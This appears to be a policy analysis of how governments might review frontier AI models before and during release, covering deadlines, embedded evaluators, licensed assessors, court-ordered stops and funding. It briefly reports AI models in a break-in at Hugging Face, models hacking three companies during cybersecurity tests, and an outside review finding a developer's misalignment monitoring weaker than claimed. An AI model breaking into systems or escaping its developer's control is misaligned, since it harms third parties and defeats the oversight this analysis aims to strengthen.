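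For example, a company that sells software for reading chest scans could plan to retrain it on images from more types of scanner. The plan might require the new version to find at least as many tumours as the old one on a fixed set of scans, without raising more false alarms. If the new version passed, the company could release it. The company would normally need another review to make the software detect a different disease.

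Having the FDA review a company's plan for predictable updates in advance should save time, but there isn't yet enough experience to show how much, or whether patients remain as safe. After reviewing the plan, the FDA relies on the company to apply it honestly. A test that was adequate when the agency approved it could also become outdated as hospitals or patients change.

Safety fixes are probably the best candidates for change plans at an AI gateway. A developer could get advance permission to install a stricter classifier if it blocked a known attack and allowed a set of harmless requests. Anthropic's replacement classifier for Fable 5 might have qualified. A plan would be much less suitable for a new round of training meant to make a model more capable, because the developer can't list in advance every ability the model might gain.

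The office could check its exemptions by giving a full review to a random tenth of the updates it would normally exempt. In the example with 19 submissions, that would mean about one extra review every two years. If those reviews took as long as the others, the average total time would rise by only about five days. Such a small sample would be slow to reveal a badly drawn exemption, so this check would be much more useful at a gateway that handled hundreds of updates.

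### What happens when time runs out

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could deploy a model without penalty if CAISI failed to finish its evaluation on time, even if CAISI was late because it lacked staff or computers. Khan therefore expects the rule to constrain developers least when CAISI is busiest. Khan adds that automatic permission reverses the usual logic of precaution. The developer would still be liable for severe harm, but paying damages would not undo a catastrophe.

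Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations it must complete, or giving it a time-limited extension instead of letting the model through automatically. The queue example shows how much an extension could help if the office would otherwise drop an expired file and the developer would then deploy the model.

| Submissions a year | Deployed without a finished review after 30 days | Deployed without a finished review after 60 days |
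| --- | --- | --- |
| 13, after exemptions | 31% | 14% |
| 19 | 37% | 22% |
| 40 | 55% | 51% |

The 31% is lower than the earlier 58% because every dropped file frees the testers to start the next one. An extra 30 days helps a lot when the office is only sometimes overloaded. It makes little difference at 40 submissions, because an office that can complete 20 reviews a year can't finish most of them however long each developer waits. Khan's two suggestions therefore solve different problems, and a chronically understaffed office would need the funding.

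Extending a review deadline also leaves open what happens if the review is still unfinished when the extension ends. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would then let the developer deploy. Automatic refusal would protect the public from an untested model, but it would let an agency block any release by doing nothing. A government could punish a company by delaying its review, and a Congress that disliked AI could in effect ban new releases by cutting the testers' budget.

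The best argument for OpenAI's rule is that it gives developers a latest possible launch date, which the informal review of GPT-5.6 did not. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from being able to block a release is a legitimate aim. OpenAI would also introduce the requirement only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, so missed deadlines should be less common than they would be today. Because federal agencies could not use a frontier system that lacked a recognised safety evaluation, a developer that launched after a missed deadline would still have a reason to let the testers finish.

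But the rule also rewards a developer for slowing the review. A lab that took three weeks to answer a question could use up most of a 30-day period. An agency can prevent this by pausing the review period while it waits for an answer, as the FDA does for medical devices. However, reviewers can then use pauses to avoid making a decision.

Under a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA acted to stop it. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Evidence then emerged from Europe that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress ended automatic clearance and required the FDA to approve new drugs before they could be sold. Kelsey was right about thalidomide, but another reviewer could use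 the same tactic to hold back a safe drug indefinitely.

If the office missed its deadline, a limited launch might be a better default than full clearance or refusal. The developer could serve a set number of vetted customers while testing continued, with a fixed date for the final decision. This would reduce the harm from delay without exposing everyone to an untested model. Officials would need rules for choosing the customers, though, or they would face the same complaints of favouritism as in June.

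### Government evaluators inside companies

The most direct way to add government capacity is to put evaluators where developers build the models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, and Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

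Evaluators who already knew a company's systems could start work sooner and notice problems before an AI model was finished. But dividing staff among companies loses the benefit of a shared queue. Suppose the example office, with 16 submissions a year, splits into five equal teams that each serve one lab and work a fifth as fast as the whole office. The average total time would be 15 months, compared with just under five months if the same teams shared one queue. Real labs would space out their submissions more evenly than this calculation assumes, so the difference would be smaller, and a reserve team that moved to the busiest lab would reduce it further.

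Embedded evaluators might also come to adopt the company's view of its problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar concern about its resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and has long limited how many years an inspector can stay at one site. Rotation also reduces the familiarity that makes the arrangement useful.

The bigger drawback may be the system's setup time. Hashim and colleagues note that the Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act's other measures would start only after 18 months. A voluntary regime would have to cover the models released in the meantime.

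### Private assessors and the September accord

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would rely on independent verification organisations instead of direct government testing. Under MONITOR, private assessors would do the testing, but a developer would still need government approval before release. FRONTIER is closer to continuous supervision. Its July text would require the largest developers to retain a licensed assessor, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate.

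To get a licence, an assessor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it.

Under FRONTIER, the largest developers would have to hire an assessor within a year of the government licensing the first one with room for a client, or within 90 days of reaching the size threshold, whichever is later. This avoids requiring companies to hire assessors that don't exist. But a delay in licensing would delay the safety check, whereas Europe's shortage of certifiers delayed the medical devices themselves. The start date also depends on only one assessor having capacity, so if that assessor could take one client and six developers needed one, the other five could still face a shortage.

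*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece in the newsletter amuse on X, warns that a shortage of qualified assessors could have the same effect as a ban, especially for a new company with limited cash. It offers no data on the likely number of assessors, and the July thresholds would exclude most new companies. It also notes that the bill would have the GAO examine the assessors' capacity and independence every year, which could reveal a shortage but wouldn't fix it.

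The six companies that signed the September accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) voluntarily agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance.

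The accord sets no date for auditors to finish, so it can't delay a launch unless a company chooses to wait. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then release several models before the auditor reported anything. The short hiring period also favours auditors who are available immediately, who may not be the best.

| Proposal | Who tests or audits | Must this finish before release? | Who can stop a model |
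| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Yes, unless CAISI misses its deadline | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes | The government, by withholding approval |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed verification organisations | No, reports are periodic | The government, in an emergency |
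| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered outside evaluators | No, reviews are regular | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| September accord | Auditors that companies hire | No | The developer |

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration might create an independent regulator to vet AI models with industry input. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers and charges them fees. Such a body could hire more freely than a government office, but AI has far fewer companies than stockbroking, so each one would have more influence over its regulator.

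### Stopping companies from choosing a lenient evaluator

A developer that picks its own evaluator can look for a lenient one, which Anthropic's framework calls "evaluator shopping". In the earlier example, a choice of five assessors raised an unsafe model's chance of approval from 10% to 41%. If an agency assigned one assessor at random and the developer couldn't try another, that chance would return to 10%.

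Anthropic proposes that agencies rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. The agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Anthropic also suggests a common industry fund to pay evaluators, disclosure of their financial ties, and waiting periods before their staff could take certain jobs.

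The best evidence for random assignment comes from an experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it for two years with the state's environmental regulator and published the results in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy.

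Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. This is strong evidence that the full set of changes worked, but not of how much random assignment contributed on its own. The rechecks, in which a second inspector measures the same chimney again, may have mattered most. They would be harder to copy for AI because nobody knows the true chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe, so a reviewer's estimate can't be checked against it.

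Ratings could introduce their own bias. If an agency rewarded persuasive public reports, an evaluator might neglect classified work or findings that it couldn't explain publicly. The July FRONTIER text would instead require officials to revoke an assessor's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This would make leniency risky, but an assessor could protect itself by reporting every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

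Anthropic's more recent draft bill seems to rely less on separating evaluators from developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, a lab could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. That condition would be difficult to enforce, because an evaluator hoping for another contract may soften its conclusions without being asked.

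Better evaluators also achieve little if nobody acts on their findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

### Who can order a stop

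Under options in Anthropic's framework, an agency could fine a developer or bar it from deploying new models if the developer had, for example, skipped an evaluation or given the evaluator too little time. The agency could also act if the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. In one version, it could not substitute its own opinion of the risk for the evaluator's, and in another it would have to persuade a court.

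The draft bill adopts a strict form of the court requirement. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that the model would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure over 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

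This rule would require both the department and the judge to agree to a stop, so there would be fewer false rejections but more false approvals than if the department decided alone. Another shutdown like Fable 5's would be less likely, but it would also be harder to stop a truly dangerous model. Court proceedings would delay a stop when it is most urgent, unless the judge could issue a temporary order, which Anthropic's framework allows.

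Anthropic has a clear interest in limiting the government's power after what happened in June. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the draft's enforcement weaker than FRONTIER's and objects that the draft would override important state laws. Charlie Bullock, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that the emergency power is weaker but thinks there may be a reason for this if people don't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. Bullock also considers the draft better than FRONTIER on auditors' access to information.

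### Testing before and during a launch

A developer can reduce delay by giving testers access before the model is finished, but later training may change the results. A review office could test an early version for dangerous capabilities and test the safeguards on the final version. If two-thirds of an 18-day review took place early, only 6 days of testing would remain after the model was finished. Testers would have to repeat some of the early work if further training made the model noticeably more capable.

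A staged release also lets testing overlap with use. GPT-5.6's limited launch gave its private testers up to 13 more days before everyone could use the model. The first customers can reveal ordinary faults and how the model behaves in real work. They are less likely to reveal rare misuse, since a company that has passed a government check probably won't try to build a biological weapon. A first stage with few reported problems is therefore better evidence that the model is reliable than that it is safe from determined attackers.

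### Reviews on a fixed schedule

A scheduled review can take place without delaying any launch. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted version, get access to the developer's most capable models and ask questions. It would then publish its own assessment, including any disagreement with the report's main claims. Between risk reports, safety reports would cover major new models.

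METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, published in October 2026, shows what this can achieve. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

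METR was much more critical of the evidence. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An evaluator who saw only the published report would probably have overestimated the monitoring.

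The review did not block anything, which probably made it easier for METR to publish such an uncertain answer. A mandatory gateway would have required a yes or no based on the same evidence. But the review appeared about three months after the date Anthropic's conclusion applied to, and by then the company had already developed Mythos 5.1. If limited capabilities are the main reason for thinking a model is safe, that conclusion may be out of date as soon as a more capable model arrives.

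A six-month schedule is slow for frontier AI. A model released at a random point in the cycle would wait three months on average for the next report, and at most six. OpenAI published the safety report for its next major model 69 days after GPT-5.6's limited launch, so a full cycle could cover two or three generations of models. Anthropic accepts that reports may need to become more frequent if progress accelerates. Adding a review whenever capabilities rose sharply would help more than only shortening the cycle, because that is when the previous conclusion is least reliable.

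### Models that a company uses itself

A review gateway at release does not cover models that a company uses only internally. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in was an advanced internal prototype, so a review before public launch would have come too late.

Several proposals cover companies' internal use of AI models. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before companies deployed models internally. Under the July FRONTIER text, licensed assessors would examine risks from internal use, and large developers would normally send the government a summary of those risks every three months. OpenAI wants periodic outside assessments of highly capable internal models. Anthropic would include internal models in its risk reports if they were substantially riskier than the models it sold.

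Periodic reports would not slow a company's research much, but an agent can cause harm within hours, before the next report is due. Requiring a test before each internal deployment would catch problems earlier, but it could overwhelm the reviewers. If five labs each wanted to use six new internal versions a year, they would add 30 submissions to the workload of an office that can complete 20. The rule would need to distinguish a researcher's brief experiment from a deployment that gives thousands of agents access to the company's systems.

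Even an early internal gateway leaves some risk, because someone has to run the model to test it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation in which OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off. Lau and colleagues also describe an incident in which Anthropic's models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. More evaluation can therefore create more opportunities for such accidents. Secure test systems would do more to prevent them than another approval step. Anthropic's framework would require outside evaluators to protect any risky model they received.

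Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed slowing the use of powerful new models to develop more advanced ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model this way, and that evaluators with "employee-like access" would work inside the companies. A fixed wait is easier to plan around than a queue of unknown length, and it would give the evaluators time to work. But it would delay safe models as much as dangerous ones, and the time would be wasted if there were too few evaluators.

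### Paying for capacity

All of these designs need people who can test frontier models, and the simplest way to pay for them is a fee. In American drug review, company fees funded extra reviewers. The fee in the July FRONTIER text would cover only the cost of registering developers, not testing. Khan estimates that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Split equally among five labs, that would be $20 million each, or about 0.6% of the yearly AI spending of a company that had just reached FRONTIER's $10 billion threshold.

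Industry could therefore afford a much larger testing office, but an office with five funders would be vulnerable if one left or threatened to leave. A compulsory fee, set by law and not dependent on test results, would reduce that risk. Paying the fee into a common fund, as Anthropic suggests for private evaluators, would also help.

More funding doesn't immediately give a review office more testers. OpenAI wants CAISI to have faster hiring procedures, competitive pay and temporary posts for researchers from industry. Khan points out that a credible evaluator would have to hire people who had worked at frontier labs, since few others have the skills. Some would later go back to the labs, so the office would need rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods before they could return. But strict rules could deter the people it most wanted to hire.

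Automated tests can add review capacity faster. They are best at repetitive work, such as checking whether a new version still resists thousands of known attacks. Automating that work would free people to look for new attacks. Automated tests are less useful for judging how a model will behave in untested situations. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. An automated test might therefore clear a complex system quickly but wrongly.

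The US government's cloud-security programme, FedRAMP, has tried to speed up a congested gateway. Cloud companies generally need its authorisation before federal agencies can use their services. They hire private assessors to examine their security, and the programme office reviews the results. In March 2025 the office announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks that companies can repeat as their systems change. It also removes the requirement for a federal agency to sponsor the application.

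The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, reported 114 authorisations in the first ten months of the 2025 budget year, more than twice the total for the previous year. It said the wait for a final authorisation had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks. By Little's law, those figures imply that the number of files in final review at a time fell from roughly 50 to about 13. The reported waits don't include the time companies spend preparing or working with an assessor, so the full process can still take much longer.

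Automation can't have caused most of that improvement, because the new route was still a small pilot and nearly all the authorisations came through the old one. Simpler central checks are a more likely cause. This suggests that an office can sometimes clear a backlog by no longer repeating others' work, but the authorisation figures don't show whether the faster reviews missed more security flaws.

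FedRAMP also had far more applicants than a frontier gateway would, which is why Khan doubts that frontier AI needs private assessors too. The programme's automated checks are easier to apply to AI. An AI gateway could rerun a standard set of tests after every update and send only unexpected results to its staff, as long as people regularly looked for dangerous changes the tests had missed.
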